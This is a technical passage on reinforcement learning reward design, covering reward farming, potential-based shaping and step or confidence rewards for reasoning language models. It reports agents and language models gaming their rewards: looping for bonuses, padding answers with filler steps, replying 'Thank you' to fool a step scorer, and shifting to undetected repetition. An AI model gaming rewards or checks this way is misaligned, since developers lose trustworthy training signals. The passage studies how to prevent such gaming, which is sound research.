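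Klassen's 2016 lecture on their paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. Without discounting, enough round trips give more reward than reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the start.

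Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes a hypothetical vacuum cleaner that is scored on how much dirt it cleans up. It can raise its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Agents in the strategy game StarCraft II did something similar, according to Dharna and colleagues. They were supposed to defeat an enemy and received reward for damaging it, including its shields. Some enemy units' shields regenerate, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

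In all these cases, the rewarded event can happen again and again. The vacuum cleaner puts the dirt back itself, and the game restores the boat's targets. In NetHack, a dungeon game, there is just a large supply of monsters. Many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points instead of pursuing the game's final goal. These examples show that agents can fail in this way, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens, because people collect them for being surprising.

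### When stopping beats trying

A penalty per step has the opposite effect. Suppose each step has a penalty of 0.05, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the agent can end the episode at any time by stepping into a pit that gives no reward. Without discounting, the return for reaching a goal 10 steps away is 0.5, so the agent should go there. If the goal is 25 steps away, the return is −0.25, compared with −0.05 for stepping into the pit, so the best policy is to step into the pit immediately.

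The pit is even more attractive to an agent that hasn't found the goal yet, since wandering for 640 steps incurs a total penalty of 32. MiniGrid's formula avoids this problem because it subtracts the penalty for slowness from the completion reward, which never falls below 0.1.

Adding the same number to every step's reward makes no difference if every episode has the same length. But if the agent can affect when an episode ends, a positive number rewards it for prolonging the episode and a negative one for ending it early. DIAYN adds a constant to its reward so that a simulated robot doesn't gain by falling over and ending the episode.

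Simulations of walking robots often end an episode once the robot's torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this saves computing time and prevents further penalties for the energy the fallen robot uses while thrashing about. Those penalties would obscure the value of the good steps before the fall. But if the energy penalty for walking exceeds the reward for it, the same rule lets the robot avoid the penalty by falling.

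### Survival bias in imitation

Some agents learn by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. In *adversarial imitation learning*, a discriminator estimates the probability *D* that a state and action came from the expert instead of the agent, and the agent's reward increases with *D*. A perfect copy gets *D* = 0.5 because its behaviour is indistinguishable from the expert's.

One common reward is −ln(1 − *D*), which is always positive. An agent therefore earns something for every step it survives, however badly it imitates the expert. Another choice, ln *D*, is always negative, so every step costs something. Suppose the expert reaches the goal in 20 steps, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

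| Reward | Perfect copy, 20 steps | Poor copy (*D* = 0.2), forever | One very bad step (*D* = 0.01) that ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − *D*) | 12.6 | 22.3 | 0.01 |
| ln *D* | −12.6 | −160.9 | −4.6 |
| ln *D* − ln(1 − *D*) | 0 | −138.6 | −4.6 |

The positive reward favours an agent that never reaches the goal, while the negative one favours quitting at once. This *survival bias* can go unnoticed because, in many tests with simulated walking robots, the expert also stays upright for as long as possible. In these tests, a positive reward makes an imitation method look better than it is.

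The difference between the two logarithms gives the right order in this example, but it can fail early in training. If the discriminator correctly classifies the agent's behaviour everywhere, *D* stays below 0.5, so every reward is negative and the agent again gains by ending the episode early.

In 2018, Kostrikov and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy. Most programs give the time after an episode a value of 0, which is the worst possible value when all rewards are positive and the best when all are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had the discriminator also score the state after the end, so the agent could learn from the expert's recordings whether ending the episode was good.

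### Fading the bonus or paying it once

A designer can reduce λ to zero during training, which fits Barto and Şimşek's view that intrinsic reward should be temporary. The final reward has the same optimal policy as the task. But in the corridor at γ = 0.99, the key loop is worth more than the goal until λ falls to about 0.2. If λ falls steadily from 1 to 0, farming the key loop is the best policy for the first 80% of training, and by then the agent may have stopped trying anything else.

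Fading the exercise reward faster leaves less time for exploration. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) notes that the right balance depends on both the task and the agent's progress, so designers often have to search for a good λ. Fading also means that a fully trained agent no longer earns any reward for exercise itself.

Rewarding each event only once per episode removes the gain from repeating it. Metoyer tested two versions of this approach. In the first, an automatic rule classified the agents in all 10 seeds as farming, but replays showed that they were prolonging their episodes instead of repeating events. In a corrected version, agents solved the task in all 20 seeds without farming or prolonging episodes.

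The list of rewarded events has to be short, and each event can be rewarded only once. If every new view of the grid counts as an event and earns 0.09, 11 new views earn about as much as reaching the goal. The agent also needs to remember which events it has already been rewarded for, or two identical situations will give different rewards. A second use of a skill earns nothing, even when the task requires it, so the agent is rewarded only for milestones.

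Sometimes the designer can change what counts as an event. Dharna and colleagues report that an agent rewarded for new screens in *Pokémon Red* stayed in the first town because animated flowers and water kept changing the picture. The cause was obvious, so the designer could easily fix it by raising the amount of change needed for a screen to count as new. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map.

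### Keeping the two rewards apart

An agent can estimate its future task reward and its future intrinsic reward separately, as the random network distillation agents of Burda, Edwards and colleagues did. Their estimate of task reward stopped at the end of each episode, but their estimate of intrinsic reward, which was given for novelty, continued into the next episode.

If the agent can exercise in the next episode too, it loses only one step of exercise reward by finishing. Finishing gives it 1 now, exercising gives it *b* now, and later exercise rewards are the same either way. The agent should therefore finish whenever *b* is below 1, rather than below 0.01 as in the calculation at the start of the section. Finishing loses it somewhat more if it has to walk back to the key before exercising again.

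The drawback is that the agent loses little intrinsic reward by failing. If it dies in a game, it keeps collecting novelty rewards in the next episode, so only the task reward gives it a reason to be careful. That can be useful for exploration in a game, but it is a poor incentive for a robot that can break.

Separate estimates also allow different discount factors. With γ = 0.9 for exercise, endless exercise is worth 10*b* instead of 100*b*, even if γ stays at 0.99 for the task. But the agent then undervalues any skill that takes a long time to yield reward.

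Latyshev and Panov describe a more complete separation, in which the agent has two policies. An exploration policy gathers experience and trains only on intrinsic reward, while a task policy can learn from that experience using only the task reward. The intrinsic reward then can't make the task policy prefer farming, but it can still lead to wasted data. If the exploration policy spends its episodes picking up a key, the task policy learns little about reaching the goal. The task policy also has to learn from behaviour that may be very different from its own.

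### Putting the task first

Chen and colleagues let the agent maximise the sum only among policies that do as well as possible at the task. Writing *J* for expected return, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J_{\text{task+int}}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

The right-hand side of the constraint is unknown, since finding the best task policy is the original problem. Their method, EIPO, therefore trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it as a standard of comparison. The main policy trains on

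$$(1+\alpha)\,r^{\text{task}} + r^{\text{int}}$$

EIPO increases α when the main policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, and reduces α when it earns more. For example, if α is 0.5, the main policy is 2 points behind and the step size is 0.1, α rises to 0.7 and the weight on task reward rises from 1.5 to 1.7.

The two policies take turns gathering data, and each learns from the other's data as well as its own. This reduces the amount of data needed but relies on the policies behaving similarly, so EIPO limits how much they can differ. Chen and colleagues found that switching after every update hurt performance, perhaps because neither policy had enough time to improve. EIPO instead switches when the current policy stops making progress.

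Chen and colleagues tested EIPO mainly with random network distillation on 61 Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the novelty reward helps a great deal, while in *James Bond* it makes the agent much worse than task reward alone. EIPO matched the better method in both games. They report consistent gains across all 61, and in some games EIPO did better than several strong methods with and without intrinsic reward.

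How strict EIPO's constraint is depends on how good its task-only policy is. If that policy hasn't found any task reward, the main policy satisfies the constraint however it behaves. This lets it explore freely in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but would also let it farm the exercise reward. Once the task-only policy is good, if EIPO worked perfectly, the agent would exercise its abilities for their own sake only when this didn't reduce its task return. In the corridor, any detour reduces the discounted task return, so the exercise reward could only affect which of the equally fast routes the agent takes.

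### A reward that differs from the goal

The remedies so far start from an intrinsic reward that a person wrote, but a program can also learn one. Metoyer cites a 2018 method by Zheng, Oh and Singh that adjusts the intrinsic reward by gradient ascent on the task return. The agent learns from both rewards, and the program then changes the intrinsic reward in the direction that would have made that learning raise the task return more. An intrinsic reward that led to farming would lower the task return, so the program would tend to correct it. But if the agent never completes the task, there is no task return to learn from, which is when an intrinsic reward is most needed.

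Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg gave a general argument for such searches in 2010. They distinguished the designer's goal, which scores the agent's whole history, from the reward that the agent learns from. The best reward is the one whose agent scores highest on the designer's goal:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\text{history of an agent trained on } r)\big]$$

*F* is the designer's score, averaged over the environments the agent might face. If the goal is among the candidate rewards, the best candidate does at least as well as the goal. An agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan would need no other reward. For a limited agent, a different reward can do better because it can make up for what the agent can't remember, foresee or learn in time.

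A simple example is a corridor agent that has a correct model of the rules but plans only two steps ahead. Under the task reward alone, no plan it considers earns any reward until the door is open, so it has no reason to fetch the key. If it also receives 0.1 for first picking up the key and 0.1 for first opening the door, there is always a reward within its planning range. It can plan to pick up the key from the start, to open the door once it has the key, and to reach the goal once the door is open. It reaches the goal in six steps, the fewest possible, even though the designer did not value picking up the key for its own sake.

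An agent that plans six steps ahead finds the same route without the bonus. Whether the bonus is useful therefore depends on the agent's limits, and a bonus that helps a limited planner can harm a better one. If every pick-up earns a reward of 0.1, the two-step planner still reaches the goal, as long as it breaks ties between opening the door and picking up the key again in favor of the door. An unlimited planner with γ = 0.99 never reaches the goal, because repeatedly picking up the key has a higher return.

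## Shaping rewards that leave the task unchanged

The bonus for picking up the key misled the unlimited planner because dropping the key carried no penalty. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles for the same reason, since riding away from the goal was not penalised either. If the reward is 1 for every metre closer and the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding in a circle with a radius of 20 metres earns about 40 per lap, all of it during the half that brings the bicycle closer. Without discounting, 25 laps earn as much as riding straight to the goal, and further laps earn more.

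### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy from 1999 is to charge for moving away. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal. Moving from *s* to *s′* then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over *N* steps, with the usual discounting:

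$$(\gamma\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+\gamma(\gamma\Phi_2-\Phi_1)+\dots+\gamma^{N-1}(\gamma\Phi_N-\Phi_{N-1})=\gamma^N\Phi_N-\Phi_0$$

The γ in the formula gives both copies of each intermediate potential the same discount, so they cancel, as drive values do without discounting. If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the term γ^NΦ_N shrinks to zero and leaves −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The same argument applies from any later state, so the best action in each state doesn't change either.

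If state A has potential 0, state B has potential 1, and γ is 0.99, then moving from A to B earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Moving back earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.99 after one step of discounting, so the round trip earns 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.

The discount factor in the formula matters. The table compares the formula with Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), which omits the factor, for an agent that starts in A and continues forever.

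| Behaviour | Extra return with γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) | Extra return with Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Go back and forth | 0 | 0.50 |
| Go to B and stay | 0 | 1 |

In the middle column, the agent receives 0.99 when it moves to B and then loses 0.01 for each step it stays there, which eventually cancels the gain. The simpler formula has no such penalty, so it gives the agent a lasting reason to prefer B.

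A reward that comes to the same total for every policy can still help an agent learn, because it arrives sooner than the task reward. Ng and colleagues suggested using the best achievable task return as the potential, when the designer knows it. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, that return is 0.951 at the start. A correct step then has a combined reward of exactly 0, while walking into the wall costs 0.0095 immediately, so even an agent that looks one step ahead can find the way. (A designer with such a complete table would hardly need to train an agent, but a rough guess at the potential is just as safe.)

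Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

### The last step of an episode

When an episode ends after *N* steps, the term γ^NΦ_N remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to end. Suppose an agent is one step from both a goal, which gives a reward of 1, and a pit, which gives 0. The designer has mistakenly given the pit a potential of 2, while the agent's current state and the goal have potential 0. With γ = 0.99, stepping into the pit earns a shaped reward of 1.98 and reaching the goal earns 1, so an agent that maximizes shaped reward should choose the pit.

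Grześ (2017) solves this by setting the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, whatever state the agent is in. The agent then earns 0 from the pit. The rule also has to cover episodes that end because of a time limit, or an agent could gain extra reward by running out of time in a state with high potential.

In the corridor, the designer could give a potential of 0.1 to every state in which the agent holds the key, and 0 to the rest. Picking up the key then adds 0.099 to the reward, each step of carrying it subtracts 0.001, and reaching the goal subtracts 0.1. Over the six-step route, the discounted sum of these changes is 0. Dropping the key would also cancel the reward for picking it up.

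The reward for relieving a need resembles a shaping reward with minus the drive as the potential, but it lacks the discount factor. It matches the right-hand column of the table. Without the discount factor, the agent receives a penalty for unmet needs at each step, which is 0.0075 for a drive of 0.75 at γ = 0.99. This penalty is why Metoyer's optimal policies still pressed the reset button. If Metoyer had included the discount factor and set the final potential to 0, the needs would have had no effect on the optimal policy. The same correction would leave an animal whose only reward is relief with no reason to eat.

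### Rewards that depend on the past

The theorem requires potentials that depend only on the state, but most intrinsic rewards also depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a novelty bonus might give 1 the first time the agent moves into cell 4 and 0.71 when it repeats the same move. A fixed table of potentials can't produce both numbers because it always gives the same reward for the same move.

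*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reviews how researchers have loosened this requirement in stages. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko let the potential change over time. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any reward that depends on a single move into potential-based form. Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this method protects only the first action of an episode. They instead proposed fading the extra reward to zero, which means training without it for part of the time.

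Forbes and colleagues found a simpler conversion, which they call *potential-based intrinsic motivation*. The agent receives its intrinsic rewards as usual until the last step of the episode, when it pays them all back. Because a late charge is discounted more than an early reward, the repayment has to be larger:

$$F'_{N-1}=-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

Suppose an agent receives bonuses of 1 and 0.5 in the first two steps of a three-step episode with γ = 0.9. The penalty at the third step is 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 ≈ 1.79, so the discounted total of the bonuses and penalty is 1 + 0.45 − 1.45 = 0.

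The bonuses an agent has already collected will later be deducted from its reward, and its next action can't change that deduction. Any bonus it collects from now on will also be deducted, so the best action is the one that is best for the task. This proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on what the agent does later. Forbes and colleagues say that most empowerment rewards don't meet this condition. The exception seems to be empowerment that a designer can calculate exactly, which is a fixed property of each state and could serve as an ordinary potential.

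Forbes and colleagues deliberately delay the deduction so that the agent is slow to connect it with the bonus. An agent that quickly learned that the bonuses cancel out would ignore them. But the deductions can become very large. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 640-step episode leads to a deduction of about 615 on the last. An agent may also learn at first that the end of an episode is bad, even though the goal is often there. To reduce this bias, a *normalised* version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus before calculating the deduction.

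*Generalised reward matching* lets the designer choose when the agent repays:

$$F'_t=F_t-\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,m_{t,i}\,F_i$$

Here *m_{t,i}* is the share of the bonus from step *i* that the method subtracts at step *t*. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and no deduction can come before the bonus. Subtracting the whole bonus immediately cancels it, and subtracting it at the last step gives the earlier method. If the method subtracts the whole bonus ten steps later, the deduction for a bonus of 1 is 1.11 at γ = 0.99. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies can be written in this form.

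### Corrected bonuses in DoorKey

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in DoorKey-8x8, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for speed. The bonus was α/*n*, where *n* was the number of the agent's visits to the same cell in that episode, with or without the key. The agents had a memory and trained with PPO for 10 million steps.

The uncorrected bonus can make waiting worthwhile. With γ = 0.995, an agent next to the goal loses 0.005 by waiting a step. If α is 0.025, waiting earns 0.0125 after one visit to its cell, 0.0083 after two and 0.0063 after three. These all exceed the loss, so the agent should wait. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, the agent loses 0.01 by waiting and earns at most 0.0025.

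The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training, using the normalised version of each correction.

| Bonus | γ = 0.99, α = 0.005 | γ = 0.995, α = 0.02 | γ = 0.995, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | Not learned | Not learned |
| Uncorrected | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

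In the two settings with γ = 0.995, the agent needed a bonus to learn the task, but the uncorrected bonus made it slow to complete it. Offsetting the bonus with a deduction one or ten steps later removed nearly all of this delay. In the last setting, the ten-step version also trained faster, converging after about 1.2 million steps, compared with 6.1 million for the uncorrected bonus.

Subtracting the intrinsic reward at the end of the episode preserves the best policy, as the other two corrections do, but agents trained this way still took about 51 steps. Forbes and colleagues suggest that such a long delay before the subtraction can mislead the agent too much. Without normalisation, this method failed completely in both harder settings, and subtracting the reward after one step failed in one of them. Normalisation made little difference to the ten-step version.

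Each entry seems to come from a single training run with 16 copies of the environment. That is thin evidence, because Metoyer's agents learned the task in only about half of their runs when they had the task reward alone. The large gap between 37 and 60 steps agrees with the calculation about waiting, but the ranking of the corrections is less certain.

Forbes and colleagues also trained agents to walk along a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. Agents with no bonus found the best route in about 500 episodes, while agents given a large bonus from random network distillation needed about 4,000 to perform comparably. The normalised corrections prevented most of this delay, but only agents with no bonus or with one-step repayment took the best route in every run.

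In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) compared three intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid with versions corrected by generalised reward matching, examining how agents behaved as well as how much reward they received. The intrinsic rewards raised the agents' early task reward but also changed how they played. The correction reduced reward hacking in only some scenarios, a weaker result than one might expect from the theorem. *Minding Motivation* also notes that few studies have compared intrinsic rewards that preserve the best policies, apart from the papers that introduce them.

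*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) introduces a conversion that no longer requires the extra return to be the same for every action. The extra return can differ between actions as long as the best actions remain the best. The paper reports better results in *Montezuma's Revenge* with this conversion than with the earlier corrections or the uncorrected bonus.

### Making knowledge part of the state

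An agent that has searched an empty room still knows the room is empty when the episode ends. Subtracting its novelty bonus at that point treats it as if it had gained nothing lasting. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) therefore defines the state of a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) to include everything the agent has observed. Two agents in the same cell are then in different states if only one has searched the room.

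They divide the value of such a state into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the agent's position would be worth if the agent had learned nothing. The *value of information* is how much more reward the agent can expect because of what it has learned.

In their example, a caterpillar sits on a weed that gives 21 units of food reward per step. A nearby bush gives 150 per step with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and moving between the plants subtracts 5. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420. Checking the bush, and returning if it is empty, is worth 600. But many learning algorithms evaluate a plan as if they would never revise it, so they value moving to the bush as if the caterpillar would stay there even if it were empty. That plan is worth only 280, so the caterpillar never checks. A bonus for information can make up for this mistake.

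The potential can now depend on the agent's whole history *h*, and the extra reward is γΦ(*h_t*) − Φ(*h_{t−1}*). The same cancellation applies, so this reward doesn't change which *way of learning* is best, which is useful when one program trains another to learn.

Lidayan and colleagues tested this with two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. A learner gets ten pulls without knowing which machine is which, and an outer program trains it over many such games. At first the learners switched machines too often, so the researchers used a potential equal to the number of pulls on whichever machine paid out first. Learners improved faster and still reached the best strategy. When the researchers gave the same number directly as a bonus, the learners never reached that strategy. If the worse machine happened to pay out first, the bonus favoured staying with it.

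### Potentials that only rise

Most designers want a good final policy for one task, and a potential based on history doesn't guarantee that by itself. Lidayan and colleagues prove that it eventually does, at least approximately, if the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training. Within an episode, the agent's behaviour affects the total bonus only through the potential at the end. Because the potential never falls and has a limit, it must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on no policy can gain more than a tiny amount from the bonus.

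The number of different things an agent has ever tried is a potential of this kind. In one test, only one of 100 levers gave a reward. Agents that used the number of levers tried as the potential tried more levers than agents without a bonus, and still learned to pull the rewarding lever every time. Agents with a bonus for varied actions kept switching between the rewarding lever and others.

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth in a valley to climb out. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues tried three rewards based on the car's distance from the bottom, with ten runs each.

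- A direct reward for distance helped the car climb higher early on, but it later learned to avoid the goal and collect more of the bonus.
- Distance as an ordinary potential kept the best policy but didn't help, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back, which it has to do to gain speed.
- The greatest distance so far, smoothed over time and used as a potential, helped the car learn to reach the goal sooner without avoiding it.

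The third potential works because rolling back doesn't erase what the car has achieved. It also rewards a growing ability, which makes it the closest of these examples to a reward for capacity growth.

Prediction error can fall as well as rise, so it needs a different treatment. In a small version of the noisy television problem, Lidayan and colleagues replaced it with two potentials. One was a fixed measure of how unfamiliar each state was, and the other was the best accuracy the agent's model had reached on a fixed set of moves. Agents rewarded for prediction error watched the television and earned almost no task reward. Agents given the replacement found the task reward sooner than agents without any bonus and kept collecting it.

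The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. Once the potential levels off at 1, the extra reward is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at every step, and an agent could avoid this penalty by ending the episode early. The designer has to add up the penalties for the missing steps and apply the total when the episode ends, as Lidayan and colleagues did in Mountain Car.

### What remains of an exercise reward

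Any of these conversions would stop the corridor agent from farming the key, but they would also remove its reason to value using the key for its own sake. Exercise would become, in Aristotle's terms, a means to the product. A converted exercise reward can draw the agent's attention to picking up and opening while it learns, but a fully trained agent has no reason to choose a route that uses its abilities over an equally fast one that doesn't.

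This follows from the theorem, so choosing a different potential function won't avoid it. A designer who wants the agent to exercise its abilities for their own sake has to make exercising them affect which policy is best, and the agent will then sometimes give up task reward to do so.

The designer can limit how much task return the agent gives up for exercise. If the total return from exercise always lies between 0 and *c*, the best policy for the combined reward can lose at most *c* of the task return, because exercise can't make up for a larger loss. With a goal reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and *c* = 0.05, that allows a delay of about five steps when the agent is next to the goal. But the limit applies only to the best policy, and Metoyer's reset button showed that a capped signal can still stop an agent from learning the task.

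### Limits of the guarantees

The guarantees for shaping also concern only the best policy. Lidayan and colleagues calculate that shaping can cause an agent that looks only *k* steps ahead to lose at most 2γ^kΦ_max over those steps, where Φ_max is the largest absolute value of the potential. With Φ_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this gives the following limits.

| Steps ahead | Largest possible loss from shaping |
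|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.013 |

For an agent that looks two steps ahead, the possible loss is greater than the reward for reaching the goal. A bad potential can therefore mislead a limited learner for a long time, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

The shaping rewards also cancel only if each step subtracts the same potential that the previous step added, even if the network that estimates the potential has since changed. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and an agent moves from A, with potential 0, to B, with potential 1. It earns 0.99. If training then lowers B's potential to 0.4 and the agent goes back using the new value, it receives −0.4 instead of −1. The discounted total for the round trip is 0.99 − 0.396 = 0.594 instead of 0. Rescaling rewards during training causes a similar error if the scale changes between the two steps.

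*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey of rewards that change during training, lists features of modern systems that can affect the guarantees, including reward normalisation. Replay buffers can also affect them because they store past experience, which may include rewards calculated from an old potential. So can learning value estimates from other value estimates, since those can be wrong for much of training. According to the survey, it is still unclear how quickly a shaping reward can change without making the learner unstable.

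## Step, confidence and outcome rewards in language models

A language model trained to reason writes out its working before it answers a question. In reinforcement learning terms, each step is an action, and the state is the question and the text so far. Outcome reward is the usual task-completion reward, which the model receives if a checker accepts its final answer, regardless of the working. Some developers also reward the working itself by scoring each step, measuring the model's confidence, or giving a bonus for novelty or for citing evidence.

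### Scoring each step

A *process reward model* is a second model that reads a solution and scores each step for correctness. It learns from examples labelled by people or by a program. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model complete each partial solution eight times. They labelled its last step correct if any completion reached the right answer. A useless step passes this test easily because it leaves the problem as solvable as before.

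In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that on school maths problems, feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, but the reasoning behind those answers contained more mistakes. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step feedback on harder problems, where a reward model trained on people's labels for individual steps was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers. However, they used the reward models' scores to choose among finished solutions. This is easier than training on the scores, because the model that writes the solutions doesn't adapt to them.

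DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, decided against step scores for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- A learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources.

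DeepSeek still found such scorers useful for ranking finished answers, and cautioned that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. It had a similar problem with a learned reward for helpfulness, which kept rising during training while the model got worse at programming contests.

### How adding up scores rewards padding

If every step gets a positive score and the scores are summed, each added step raises the answer's return. The same calculation applied to delay in the corridor, with extra pick-ups instead of extra sentences. Gao and colleagues trained a small model with summed step scores and asked it for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The model wrote five sensible steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98, then kept adding steps of a single word or an emoji. The steps "ready" and "nothing" scored 0.12 and 0.13, and the whole answer had a return of 146.42.

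A larger reward for the correct answer doesn't remove the incentive to repeat steps. In the main experiments, a correct answer earned 5, while six repetitions of a step with a score of 0.9 would earn 5.4.

The table compares four ways of turning step scores into a total, for an invented solution with three steps and some variations on it.

| Solution | Sum | Minimum | Clipped at 0.5 | Difference |
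|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps (0.9, 0.8, 0.9) | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The same, then 20 filler steps at 0.2 | 6.6 | 0.2 | −6.0 | 0.9 |
| The same, then 20 true but useless steps at 0.9 | 20.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A mistake in the second step (0.9, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

*Clipping* subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0. Steps that score below the threshold lower the total and all others leave it unchanged, so a model can't raise its total by padding its answer with extra steps.

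The *difference* method rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets 0, because the checker already judges the answer. In the first row, the three rewards are 0.1, 0.8 and 0. The model learns from the return counted from each step onwards, so it still learns to avoid the mistake even though the total in the last column always equals the first step's score. Counted from the second step, the return is 0.8 for the sound solution and 0.3 for the mistaken one. The return from each step equals that step's own score, as if γ were 0 for this part of the reward.

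Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version and measured its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores (after one pass through the data) | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and differences | 30.7% |
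| Correct answer, clipped scores and differences | 31.4% |

Summed scores did serious damage, and the two corrections prevented it. The corrected scores improved on outcome reward alone by less than one percentage point here. Combining outcome reward with the corrected scores also helped most of the larger and stronger models tried, but the best of them improved by only 0.08 points on this test.

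### Judging a solution by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used the minimum step score instead of the sum. Developers who use step scores to choose among finished solutions usually rank each solution by its worst step, and Cheng and colleagues argue that training should also use the worst step's score. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its return, and later steps get 0.

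One solution from their training runs shows the effect. It began with three planning steps, which scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. Six steps of working followed, four of them with negative scores. The nine scores add up to 2.54, although the solution contains several mistakes. Counted from each step onwards, the sum is positive for all three planning steps and negative for all six steps of working, so the model learns to plan and never solve anything. The minimum is −0.70, and under that rule no step gains. (In practice Cheng and colleagues use a softened minimum that puts most of the weight on the lowest scores.)

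Because of the minimum, no number of good steps can make up for a bad one. The ceiling in Grietzer's formula similarly stopped the mathematician from faking a proof for the sake of later work.

Training with summed step scores collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged about 30 on five maths tests, down from 39.5 before training. The same model averaged 49.3 when trained on step scores alone, using the minimum instead of the sum, and 48.3 when trained only on checked answers. Models trained with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as those trained only on checked answers.

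But after 270 training steps with no checked answers, the step reward kept rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without taking into account that no solution followed. The 49.3 comes from the best version saved during training, before this happened.

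Cheng and colleagues prevented this by checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems, which raised the average score to 53.3. Most of the improvement over using checked answers alone comes from one of the five tests, where the model scored 82.5 instead of 60. The other two models they trained gained 3.8 and 2.7 points, so some benefit seems real.

A checker and a step scorer can also fail together. In a run where step scores counted double, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in correct answers. Neither the checker nor the scorer penalized the repetition, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the reward from answers that a program classed as repetitive, but the model then produced forms of repetition that the program did not detect.

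More recent methods are designed to work without a separate scorer. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one method that derives step rewards without an external reward model and another in which the model proposes counterfactual changes to identify which steps mattered.

### Paying for confidence

Some developers have dropped the checker as well. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a model only for its own confidence. A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word, and it first gives every token in its vocabulary *V* a probability. Their reward, *self-certainty*, measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the *n* tokens of an answer:

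$$\text{self-certainty}=-\frac{1}{n\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in V}\ln\big(|V|\,p_i(j)\big)$$

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, a single token earns the following.

| Probabilities | Self-certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |
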